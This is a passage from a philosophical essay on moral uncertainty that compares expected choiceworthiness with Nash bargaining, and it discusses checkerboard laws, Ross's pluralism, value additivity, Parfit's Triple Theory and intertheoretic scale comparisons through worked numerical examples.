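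For the same reason, astronomical stakes don't let a theory dominate a negotiation. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who gives almost no credence to a religion in which converting people saves them from eternal damnation. Under a weighted sum, the value of a saved soul could be large enough to offset her tiny credence, so that all her money would go to conversions. In a negotiation, the religion would have only a small share of the influence, however high the stakes.

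### A compromise that no average selects

The Nash rule can select options that a weighted sum never would. Suppose two equally credible theories score three options as follows, with a disagreement point of 0 for each theory. The last row shows a coin flip between A and C.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Nash product (equal credence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
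| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

If the person can't flip a coin, the Nash rule selects B by 16 to 0. No weighted sum selects B, because it always averages 4, while either A or C averages at least 5 whatever the credences. Changing the exchange rate doesn't help, because multiplying a theory's scores has the same effect as giving it more weight. Newberry and Ord count this against MEC. They think an option that is moderately good on both theories may be more appropriate than either extreme when the best option on each theory is barely tolerable on the other.

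But both theories rank the coin flip above B. Their scores come from their own judgements about gambles, so each counts an even chance of 10 or 0 as equal to a certain 5, whatever anyone else thinks about risk. If the person could flip a coin and chooses B anyway, she violates pairwise unanimity. Someone who recommends B has to show that lotteries are unavailable, or give a reason for refusing them that neither theory supplies.

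If she flips the coin, she ends up doing A or C. Either way, one theory ranks her act best and the other ranks it worst. The coin gives the theories equal chances, but it does not give her an act acceptable to both, and the original attraction of compromise was finding such an act.

Some hedging options are still chosen when lotteries are available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider options that score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, with the disagreement point at 0 on each. The Nash rule selects the middle option over every lottery as long as the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a weighted sum of the same scores selects it over the same range. Once lotteries are available, whatever the Nash rule selects also has the highest weighted sum, or ties for it, at some set of weights. Bargaining adds a way to find those weights without first comparing the theories'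 scales.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar difficulty in the case of James, who is dividing a charitable budget between fighting poverty and protecting animals. Many people would want to split the money. If the good done rises in proportion to the money spent, a weighted sum recommends giving everything to one cause unless the two tie. The Nash rule can recommend a split in proportion to James's credences, but it ranks that split no higher than a lottery, weighted by his credences, that gives the whole budget to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If so, the rule recommends the split these donors want but doesn't capture their reason for wanting it.

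### What happens if the theories don't agree

People who negotiate usually have something to fall back on, such as another job offer. Moral theories have no such fallback, so someone has to stipulate a disagreement point, the result if no agreement is reached. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several, including the worst available score on each theory, a lottery over which theory decides, and a fixed default such as doing nothing.

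The choice of fallback affects whether the theories can reach a deal and who benefits from it. In the example with A, B and C, if the fallback is a lottery over which theory decides, it is worth 5 to each theory. B would make both worse off, so they could never settle on it. Suppose instead that theory 2 could secure 4 without an agreement and theory 1 could secure nothing. The Nash rule would select a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of C. Theory 2 does better only because its fallback is better, so the result is fair only if that fallback was fair.

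Kaczmarek and colleagues model theories as traders in a market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of a person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like, and they make a deal only if both gain from it. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40 per cent in one that favours local soup kitchens. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good when spent on the favoured cause. If the amounts of good are comparable between the theories, MEC sends everything to deworming. Under the market approach, the representatives have nothing to trade, so the donor splits the money 60–40.

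A second donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. If the theories' representatives acted separately, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their efforts would cancel out, which is worth 0 on both theories. If they agreed to buy anti-malarial bed nets instead, the result would be worth 3 on both. Yet buying bed nets is still wrong on each theory, because another use of the money would be better. This is a strong case for accepting a verdict that no theory endorses, since following the theories separately would waste the money by the standards of both.

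Many choices involve nothing that can be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to our credence in the theory. They imagine mine shafts that are flooding, with giraffes in shaft A and canaries in shaft B. A canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's on Peter Singer's view, and they assume for illustration that it counts a quarter as much on Shelly Kagan's.

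| Option | Singer | Kagan |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |

At equal credence, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft scores higher on both views, so the representatives agree to it, although neither theory ranks it best. A simple average instead favours blocking shaft B, by 12.5 to 12. But in the description of the case, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if neither shaft is blocked. That would raise the scores for blocking neither to 18 and 9, and the average would then favour it too.

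When no deal is possible, the verdict depends on the lottery. Suppose you have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should push a man, George, in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so there is a 10 per cent chance that you should kill him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers a version in which you do whatever the lottery makes most likely. You would then leave George alone, but only because the more credible theory alone determines the verdict. You would not choose B in the earlier example on either version, because each theory does better in the lottery.

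The outcome also depends on how many decisions are negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

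| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers the two choices separately, the theories disagree about each, so she should flip a coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she should let two people die and reduce extinction risk. This scores 9 on both theories because it follows each one on the choice that is more important according to that theory. Two settlements that look fair separately can therefore score lower on both theories than one combined settlement.

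Settling every decision of one's life in a single negotiation would be safest, but nobody could do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person should consider whatever plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should. This resolves her case, but someone who faces the two choices a year apart, without foreseeing the second, will still flip two coins.

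In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. By the time the paper was published in 2024, as Kaczmarek and colleagues report, they thought that neither approach was clearly better.

### Which compromises people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested whether ordinary people's idea of a good compromise is closer to adding or to multiplying. They asked US adults recruited online to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals that affected three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, make visits cheaper, or lengthen lives.

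In one scenario, a proposal would cut the average cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for all three. Adding the benefits favours the unequal proposal by 203 to 153, but multiplying them favours the equal one by 132,651 to 10,201.

The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios of this kind, found 162 in which the two rules disagreed, and tested 18 of them. Participants saw only the numbers in one condition and also saw charts in the other three. Each condition had 216 responses. With charts, between 145 and 165 responses per condition matched the Nash product, and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Without charts, 116 matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. A second set of scenarios, with randomly chosen benefits, showed the same tendency.

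The results with charts are more convincing than those without. In control scenarios, where both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 cases, or 42 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. With charts, they chose it in 64 to 76 per cent of cases. The participants were also unusual, since only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test on reading charts passed.

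Moore and colleagues tested whether people were simply choosing the most equal proposal by comparing the Nash product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the Nash product's choice whenever the two rules disagreed, whatever the size of the penalty.

The experiment is good evidence about what people call a compromise between groups, but weaker evidence about moral uncertainty. The groups' benefits were in dollars, minutes, days and years, so participants could compare them directly, which critics say we can't do with moral theories. Participants also couldn't choose a lottery. And someone might think the unequal proposal would do more good and should go ahead, while agreeing that the equal one is the better compromise. Moore and colleagues suggest applying their method to conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger while worrying about animal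 welfare, which would be a more direct test.

### Checkerboard laws

Even a compromise that everyone recognises as a compromise can be unprincipled. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a country divided over abortion whose parliament bans it for women born in even-numbered years and permits it for women born in odd-numbered ones. He used the term "checkerboard laws" for laws like this, which treat similar cases differently on grounds that nobody thinks matter.

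Dworkin accepted that such a law might be fair in one sense, because each side would get a share of influence over the result. Each side might also prefer it to losing completely. He concluded that the law's fault was instead a lack of what he called integrity. The state has to justify one half of the law with a principle that it must reject to justify the other half.

The objection applies most clearly to settlements that use lotteries. Suppose the pharmacist faces the same choice every month and flips a coin each time. She keeps her promise to one clinic and breaks it to the next, although the two cases are alike. Neither of her theories supports treating the clinics differently. Choosing an act at random in proportion to one's credences, as in George's case, has the same effect over a series of decisions.

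A defender of checkerboard laws can argue that people who disagree deeply still have to live under the same laws, and that the minority has no influence if the majority's principle always prevails. On this defence, the law draws an arbitrary line because both groups of citizens matter, and nobody has to believe that birth years are morally relevant. A woman born in an even-numbered year can still object that, although this explains why the law draws a line, it doesn't explain why she should be the one disadvantaged by it.

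Even if this defence works for legislation, it doesn't easily extend to a person deciding alone. The five ministers who disagree about promises may owe one another a say, but Susan doesn't owe her theories anything, because a theory isn't a person and can't be treated unjustly. She might reply that giving each theory influence in proportion to her credence in it is the reasonable response to her evidence. But that would justify the compromise as a good response to her reasons, rather than as the result of a fair procedure.

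A better answer to Dworkin is that many compromises don't divide an issue arbitrarily. A law that permits abortion only early in pregnancy might also disappoint both sides, but it is based on the development of the fetus, which many people think is morally important. The donor who buys bed nets chooses something that both of her theories count as good. The pharmacist who splits the doses sends three to the patients in greatest danger and can explain to the others why they went without. These choices can still be wrong under every theory the person considers, but they don't treat like cases differently.

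Jenny's combined settlement is harder to classify. She refuses to kill, as common-sense morality requires, and gives her money to reducing extinction risk, as total utilitarianism requires. Neither theory endorses both decisions, but a familiar moral view does, namely that we should do as much good as we can without killing anyone. For someone who holds that view, Jenny's choice isn't a compromise, because a single theory recommends it.

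## The view that weighing belongs inside one theory

Someone who believes that we should do as much good as we can without killing anyone holds a single theory with two parts. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross defended a theory with many more parts. (He is not the Jacob Ross who wrote about accepting theories.) His theory is a form of moral pluralism, the view that there are several basic duties and none reduces to another.

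Ross provisionally lists seven kinds of duty: keeping our promises, making up for wrongs we have done, returning services, helping people get the happiness they deserve, improving other people's lives, improving ourselves, and not injuring anyone. He calls these prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it our duty if nothing else morally important were involved. Breaking a promise in order to help someone in distress is prima facie wrong because it breaks a promise, and prima facie right because it relieves distress. Whether it is right overall depends on everything about it. Ross compares this to physics, where gravity gives an object a tendency to move one way, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

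Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. In Kant's theory, as Ross describes it, the duty to keep promises has no exceptions for the sake of helping people. In G. E. Moore's, our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Against Kant, Ross says you should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so would let you prevent a serious accident. Against Moore, he supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while doing something else would produce 1,001 for B, to whom you have promised nothing. If the two acts are otherwise equal in value, Moore's theory implies that you should break the promise. Ross thinks only a much bigger difference in the good produced would justify that.

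Utilitarians can reply that the acts are never otherwise equal, because every broken promise weakens people's trust in promises. Ross answers that we can raise B's benefit until it just outweighs the damage to trust, and the utilitarian must then say that the promise no longer binds. He also imagines two men dying together with nobody else around, one of whom has made the other a promise. Ross thinks the man should still keep his promise, although breaking it could not affect general trust in promises.

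In his two main cases, Ross agrees with Moore about the accident and with Kant about the 1,001 units, but neither opponent could accept both verdicts. Where there is a third option, such as splitting the pharmacist's doses, a pluralist can think it right even if both opponents think it wrong, because pluralism is a third theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes Ross's view as a deontological theory that rivals both Kantianism and utilitarianism. So whether deontologists would reject the split depends on which deontologists one means.

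### Strengths and credences

With weights of 0.6 for her promise and 0.4 for the rescue, the pharmacist's split won by 74, against 60 for keeping the promise and 40 for sending everything to the town. The sum is the same whether she is a pluralist weighing the strengths of two duties or is torn between two theories and weighing credences, but the two kinds of weight respond to different evidence. (Ross himself thinks there are no general rules for comparing strengths, so the numbers are only a model of his view.)

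Suppose she learns that the clinic has received medicine from another supplier. As a pluralist, she might lower the strength of her promise from 0.6 to 0.1 and leave the rescue at 0.4, since strengths don't have to add up to 1. Sending everything to the town then beats the split by 40 to 39. If her weights are credences, the delivery doesn't change them, because it isn't evidence about which moral theory is true. It can only change her options' scores under the duty-based theory.

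Now suppose she reads a persuasive argument that only consequences matter. If her weights are credences, they might shift to 0.2 and 0.8, and sending everything to the town would win by 80 to 78. If she is a pluralist, the same argument challenges her whole theory. If she rejects it, the strengths of her duties stay the same, and if she accepts it, she no longer has a separate duty of promise-keeping to weigh.

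The two pharmacists also differ in what they owe afterwards. Splitting the doses leaves the clinic three short. Ross says that when we rightly break a promise, we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and have a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. The pluralist therefore believes that she did the right thing and owes the clinic something. The uncertain pharmacist doesn't know whether she owes it anything. If the consequence-based theory is true, her mistake was sending too little to the town. If the duty-based theory is true, she did wrong, and repentance may be appropriate. She could send the clinic replacements in case she owes them.

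Absolute prohibitions separate the two readings further. A strong enough opposing reason can outweigh a reason of any given strength, so no strength can represent a duty that can never be outweighed. But a pluralist who is certain that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden can rule out any option that involves it and weigh the rest. Someone who only has some credence in the prohibition can't safely do the same. If she rules out whatever an absolute theory forbids when her credence in it is 60 per cent, she needs a reason not to do so at 1 per cent. Without one, a theory she hardly believes will determine the verdict. Giving the forbidden act a score of minus infinity has the same result, while a large finite penalty lets other reasons override the prohibition.

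A pluralist can also be unsure how strong her duties are. Ross thinks we usually are unsure, and that when duties conflict we take "a moral risk" whatever we do. Suppose the pharmacist is certain of pluralism, but has two-thirds credence that the duty to keep the promise has a strength of 0.8 and the duty to rescue has a strength of 0.2, and one-third credence that the strengths are reversed.

| Option | Promise 0.8, rescue 0.2 | Promise 0.2, rescue 0.8 | Expected score |
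|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise in full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Send everything to the town | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Split the doses | 72 | 78 | 74 |

The expected scores are the same as before, and the split has the highest. Yet she is certain that it isn't the best option, because keeping the promise is better if the promise is the stronger duty, and sending everything is better if the rescue is. So pluralism makes the split unremarkable only for someone who knows how strong each duty is. Everyone else faces Susan's problem within a single theory. Ross would not call the split right in this case, because he thinks the right act is the one we would see to be our duty if we knew everything. He rejects defining it as whatever it is reasonable to think our duty.

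### Whether every scoring rule is a theory

A defender of fused scores might say that if pluralism counts as a theory, so does their rule. "Choose the option with the highest total of 0.6 times its duty score plus 0.4 times its consequence score" is a general account of which acts are right. On this view, the claim that no theory endorses the split is true only if we leave the rule off the list of theories.

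The reply is too easy, because someone can write a rule to produce any verdict, even that medicine should go to whichever place comes first in the alphabet. If such a rule counts as a theory, then for every verdict there is a theory that endorses it, and the endorsement is worthless. A better claim for the critic is that no theory in which this person has any credence endorses the verdict. That is false of a pluralist who knows her strengths, but true of Susan, who is certain that chimpanzees don't count for half. MacAskill and Ord wouldn't want to use the reply to defend her anyway, because following their rule doesn't commit her to thinking that splitting the vial is right.

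To be worth believing, a scoring rule needs a rationale beyond the averaging. Ross says that each prima facie duty rests on a definite circumstance, such as having made a promise, whose moral significance nobody can seriously deny. A theory's giving an option 80 points is not that kind of circumstance. Adding up theories can also count the same thing twice. Many duty-based theories include a duty to help people, so helping the sick may add to an option's score under both theories, whereas someone weighing duties counts it once.

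A good theory should also explain its verdicts. A pluralist can tell the clinic that it had a claim on her because of her promise, that three patients in the town had a more urgent claim, and that she will try to replace the doses. Someone with only the formula can say that the split had the highest total, but that gives the clinic no reason to accept the loss.

Finally, the verdicts should be stable across cases. If the pharmacist's weights are credences, she may keep a promise on Monday and break an identical one on Friday because a book she read in between changed her credences. That is reasonable for a rule about acting under uncertainty, but it would be odd in a theory of right and wrong. A formula with fixed weights would not have this fault.

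Ross himself gives no formula for weighing, and quotes Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". He compares judging an act to judging a poem, whose overall beauty we can't deduce from its particular merits and defects. A critic can object that this leaves a pluralist free to reach any verdict and call it perception. Ross replies that Moore is no better off, because deciding whether some knowledge is a greater good than some pleasure also depends on an opinion that nobody can prove. Because rightness depends on an act's whole nature, a pluralist who judges two cases differently must also believe that they differ in some respect. This constrains her less than a formula would, but it rules out the change between Monday and Friday.

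Suppose the pharmacist decides that the 0.6 and 0.4 formula meets these standards well enough to deserve a credence of 0.1. If she takes this from her other theories in proportion, they now have 0.54 and 0.36. The formula's own scores are 60, 40 and 74, so her new total for the split is

0.54 × 70 + 0.36 × 80 + 0.1 × 74 = 74

The other totals stay at 60 and 40. She makes the same choice by the same margins, but a theory in which she has some credence now ranks the split best. A credence of one in a million would have had the same effect. It is hard to believe that so little credence could remove a serious objection, so a critic should ask how much credence the endorsing theories have. My Favourite Option chooses on that basis, and it still favours keeping the promise, with a credence of 0.54 against 0.36 for sending everything and 0.1 for the split. She becomes a pluralist, with no moral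 uncertainty left to hedge against, only if her credence in the formula rises to 1. Until then she may also give credence to formulas with other weights, which starts the regress of rules for combining rules.

### Factors that change each other's importance

A sum of separate scores can misrepresent even a pluralist's own view. The usual name for this mistake comes from Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988), which attacks a popular way of arguing from pairs of cases. James Rachels gave the best-known example of such an argument. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems worse than the other. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, and therefore doesn't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

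The conclusion follows only if the difference between killing and letting die contributes the same amount in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two of Kagan's objections to this assumption. First, there might be another pair of cases, differing only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If both pairs are good evidence, the method proves that killing is worse than letting die and also that it isn't. Second, Kagan asks why moral factors should be added together when they might instead multiply. Suppose someone made a solemn promise to a person who no longer cares about it. If we add a score for the promise's solemnity to a score for how much she wants it kept, the promise still has force, but if we multiply the scores it has none, which seems closer to the truth.

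Defenders of Rachels's method can dispute the evidence from the conflicting pair. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, says that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken, and that each side can explain why the other's is. But one must be mistaken only if the intuitions are about killing and letting die in general. If each is only about its own pair of cases, both can be correct, as we would expect on Kagan's view.

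A clearer example of factors interacting comes from Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, who takes it from Graham Oddie. On a view inspired by Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. These illustrative scores fit that view:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 8 | 4 |
| Vicious | 1 | 3 |

Happiness adds 4 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if she is vicious, so adding a fixed score for happiness to a score for character cannot reproduce the table.

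The best defence of addition is that we chose the wrong things to add. Ross counts the matching of happiness to virtue as a good in its own right, alongside virtue and pleasure. If virtue is worth 4, happiness 1 and a match between them 3, the sums are exactly those in the table. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, also defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from the idea that some features are the ultimate bearers of value. Similarly, someone who thinks that promises made at gunpoint don't bind can say that the basic factor is having promised freely, rather than simply having promised.

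Brown argues more generally that almost any evaluation of whole situations has an additive counterpart, provided nothing is counted twice. He thinks many supposed counterexamples to addition do count something twice. If the value of any combination were the sum of the values of its parts, "she is happy and she is happy" would be worth twice as much as "she is happy". They are the same fact, so its value would have to be zero. Brown's rule therefore adds only parts that don't overlap. To the value of her being virtuous, it adds the value of its being true that *if* she is virtuous, she is happy. That amount needn't equal the value of her being happy, so the rule is compatible with the Kantian view.

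This is a good defence of addition as a way of writing down moral judgements, but it is little help to someone who wants to calculate them. She has to know how good the whole situations are before she can find the right parts to add. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case each needs its own judgement. Brown notes that addition also needs a scale with a real zero. If two parts are worth 2 and 3 and the whole is worth 5, adding 10 to every value gives 12, 13 and 15, which no longer add up.

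Kagan's problem affects the pluralist pharmacist more than the uncertain one. For the pluralist, the promise and the outbreak both matter, and either can change how much the other matters. If the clinic would have released her from the promise on hearing about the outbreak, for example, a promise that deserves a weight of 0.6 on its own deserves almost none here. Two rival theories can't interact in this way, since at most one of them is true. Each theory scores the whole act, with any interactions already included, and the expected score is a sum for the same reason that the expected roll of a die is. Kagan's objection therefore doesn't apply to that sum, though someone could still object to its risk-neutrality or its common scale.

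### Revising the theories until they agree

Derek Parfit tried to remove the conflict between theories instead of weighing them against each other. His *On What Matters* (2011) defends the Triple Theory. According to Times Higher Education's review, *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, this theory holds that an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by principles that would make things go best, that are the only ones everyone could will to be universal, and that nobody could reasonably reject. These conditions come, respectively, from consequentialism, Kant's ethics and contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could justify to each other. Parfit concluded that supporters of the three theories "are climbing the mountain on different sides", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review, *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

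Averaging combines the theories' scores without changing the theories. Parfit instead revises the theories until they forbid the same acts, so he needs no weights and can't reach a verdict that all three reject. If he is right, the pharmacist's two columns conflict only because at least one represents an inferior version of its theory.

However, people who hold the original theories may not recognise the revised ones. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, say that Parfit seeks to show that the theories are compatible, and even mutually supporting, when "suitably interpreted". The consequentialism he uses is rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results. A consequentialist who judges each act by its own results, and would send every dose to the town, can object that Parfit has left out her view. Even if the three theories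 agree on which acts are wrong, they could still give different reasons. If Parfit's answer is that all three reasons belong to one theory, he has proposed a new theory, which needs its own support.

Even without revision, some of the conflict may be an illusion. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, complains that textbooks present utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory as rival answers to the same questions, when they address different concerns. If Kagan is right, one person could accept some version of all three, and averaging them would be a mistake, because averaging divides credence among rival theories and these would not be rivals. The pharmacist's theories are rivals, since they give conflicting verdicts on where to send the same twelve doses. Even if she had 70 per cent credence that Parfit's revised theories were correct, she would still have to decide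 how much weight to give the unrevised ones.

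## Whether theories share a scale on which their scores can be added

Before the pharmacist can average her two theories' scores, she needs to know that a point on one is worth as much as a point on the other. Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging without a common unit to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. The numbers average to 11.5, but 11.5 is not an amount of anything, and the result would change if we measured the length in centimetres.

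The unit of an interval scale is a convention, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the theory. We can therefore test a fused verdict by rescaling one theory and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depends on something besides the theories and the credences, and anyone who relies on it has to explain where the exchange rate between the theories' units came from. Failing the test doesn't prove that there is no correct rate, because sums of inches and centimetres also fail it until we convert them to one unit.

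In Susan's choice between Anne and Charlotte, suppose she has equal credence in her two theories and we multiply every score on the second, on which chimpanzees count fully, by k. Leaving out the common factor of a half, the totals are:

A (all to Anne) = 50 + 50k

B (split the drug) = 49 + 98k

C (all to Charlotte) = 100k

B beats A when 48k > 1, so when k is above 1/48, and it beats C when 49 > 2k, so when k is below 24.5. A wins below that range and C wins above it. Even if Susan is wrong about the exchange rate by a factor of 20 in either direction, she should still split the drug.

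Other hedges are much less robust. If the split left each patient with only 34 units of welfare, the split would win only for k between about 0.89 and 1.06. The pharmacist's split is in between. At equal credence, it wins as long as we multiply the duty-based scores by a factor between about 0.29 and 2.67.

Rescaling has the same effect as a change in credence, because the result depends only on k multiplied by the odds that the second theory is true. Setting k at 10 when Susan's credences are equal gives the same result as leaving k at 1 and raising her credence in the second theory to about 91 per cent. So there is little point in working out one's credences carefully and then guessing the scale. The rate k has to be in the middle range for Susan to get a verdict that neither theory ranks best, because at either extreme the option that one theory ranks best wins.

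### Theories with something in common

Susan has a good reason to set k at 1, because her theories disagree only about whether Charlotte's welfare counts. MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons like this are obvious and that we make similar ones in ordinary conversation. For example, we understand what it means to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. It would be hard to explain why we understand this if wrongs on different moral views could never be compared.

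Turning these examples into a method is harder. Sepielli once proposed looking for a ratio on which two theories agree. If both imply that the step from X to Y is as big as the step from Y to Z, we treat that step as the same size on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, assuming that the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of the years lived. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, so the method sets one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian ones.

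If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, saving one is still worth 9 to a utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to a prioritarian. One prioritarian unit now equals about 17 utilitarian ones. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.) The method gives two exchange rates for the same pair of theories, so it can't be right. Sepielli has since abandoned it.

Tarsney's version matches kinds of reasons instead of ratios. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, then, other things being equal, beauty is worth the same on both. But the resulting exchange rates may be inconsistent. Suppose a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on theory 1, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on theory 2, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on theory 3. The first two rates together imply that a unit of beauty equals one unit of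 pleasure, which contradicts the third. Tarsney answers that someone with credence in all three theories needs a further belief that explains why one of these goods is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that she needs any belief about how the theories compare.

Sometimes the rate can come from a further theory. In one of their examples, Abel is unsure whether pleasure alone matters, achievement alone matters, or both do, but he knows how he would trade them off if both did. It seems reasonable for him to use that rate to compare the first two theories. Beth has the same doubts, but she is certain that if both mattered, neither could be measured against the other. It seems just as reasonable for her to treat the first two theories as incomparable. The pharmacist could follow Abel if she has some credence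 in a pluralist theory and knows how strong her two duties would be under it. She would also have to assume that each duty keeps the same strength when it is the only duty, which a defender of duties might well deny.

### A scale that belongs to no particular theory

MacAskill and colleagues defend a different source, on which choiceworthiness resembles mass. Philosophers disagree about whether an object has its mass in itself or only in relation to other objects, such as by being heavier than them. On the first view, called absolutism, everything could have been twice as massive with all the ratios unchanged. If choiceworthiness works the same way, two theories could agree on every ranking and every gamble while everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. MacAskill and colleagues call the theory on which everything matters more an amplified version of the other.

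Suppose someone has always believed that killing is ten times as wrong as letting die, and then decides that they are equally wrong. She could conclude that killing is less serious than she thought, or that letting die is more serious. Her new theory would rank her options identically either way, but MacAskill and colleagues think there is still a real difference, because different feelings would be fitting. She might blame killers less if she drew the first conclusion, and feel horror at the deaths she has allowed if she drew the second. If this is right, the argument that units are arbitrary fails, because a theory includes more than its ranking of options and gambles.

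This makes the exchange rate a matter of fact, but one that is hard to discover. They suggest that someone who is unsure of it should divide her credence among versions of a theory with different amplifications. Susan's choice then depends on the average value of k. Suppose she is almost sure that k is 1, but gives a one in ten thousand chance to a version in which k is a million. The average is about 101, far above 24.5, so she should give the whole vial to Charlotte. An equal credence in a similarly amplified version of the first theory would cancel this out. But the amplified versions agree with the originals about every choice, so it isn't clear what evidence she could use to decide how much credence to give them.

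### Scales built from a person's preferences

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 offers another starting point. He was concerned with combining people's preferences, but the mathematics also applies to moral theories. It has three conditions:

- Each theory ranks all options, including lotteries over them, in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy continuity. It must also satisfy independence, which requires that if X is better than Y, replacing a chance of Y with the same chance of X always makes a lottery better.
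- The combined ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If all the theories rank two lotteries equally, so does the combination. If every theory ranks the first at least as high and some theory ranks it higher, the combination ranks it higher.

Any combination that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the theories' scores with positive weights. Lotteries that score the same on every theory must tie, so the combined score depends only on the theories' scores. An even chance of two options must also score halfway between them, on each theory and on the combination, and the same goes for other probabilities. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which makes no difference) meets both requirements.

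Someone who dislikes weighted sums therefore has to reject one of the conditions. The Nash bargaining rule violates independence, since it can rank two extreme options equally and a coin flip between them above both. Theories with absolute prohibitions can violate continuity, and then there may be no numerical scores to add.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Splitting the vial satisfies every condition, and so does giving it all to Charlotte, though Susan should do the first if k is 1 and the second if k is 100. The theorem also does not separate credence from the exchange rate. A weight of 0.8 could belong to a theory she believes strongly, or to one she half believes and according to which a great deal is at stake.

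One response is to let the person's own preferences fix the rate. MacAskill and colleagues attribute this idea to Jacob Ross and report that Stefan Riedener, who has developed an axiomatic approach to this kind of uncertainty, endorses it. If Susan's preferences under moral uncertainty are coherent, we can find k by asking how confident she would have to be that chimpanzees count fully to be indifferent between giving everything to Anne and giving everything to Charlotte. The options differ by 50 points on each theory, so if the answer is 50 per cent, k is 1. If the answer is 20 per cent, then 0.8 × 50 = 0.2 × 50k, and k is 4. On this approach, her preferences can't be wrong about how the theories compare, because there is no further fact about it.

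MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. Kate has 80 per cent credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it away. We judge that she should give because we can see that more is at stake if Singer is right, rather than working out the stakes from a prior judgement that she should give. I think the objection is right about Kate, but the construction can still be useful. Once Susan has settled how she would choose between Anne and Charlotte, she can work out what to do about the split without making a new judgement. But she can't claim that the theories required her to choose that way, because someone with the same credences and a different rate would be just as coherent.

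In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) replaces the theories' scores with the decision-maker's desires. The example is a lottery winner deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives.

| Theory and credence | Charity | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial theory, 0.4 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Family-oriented theory, 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 424 | 40 |

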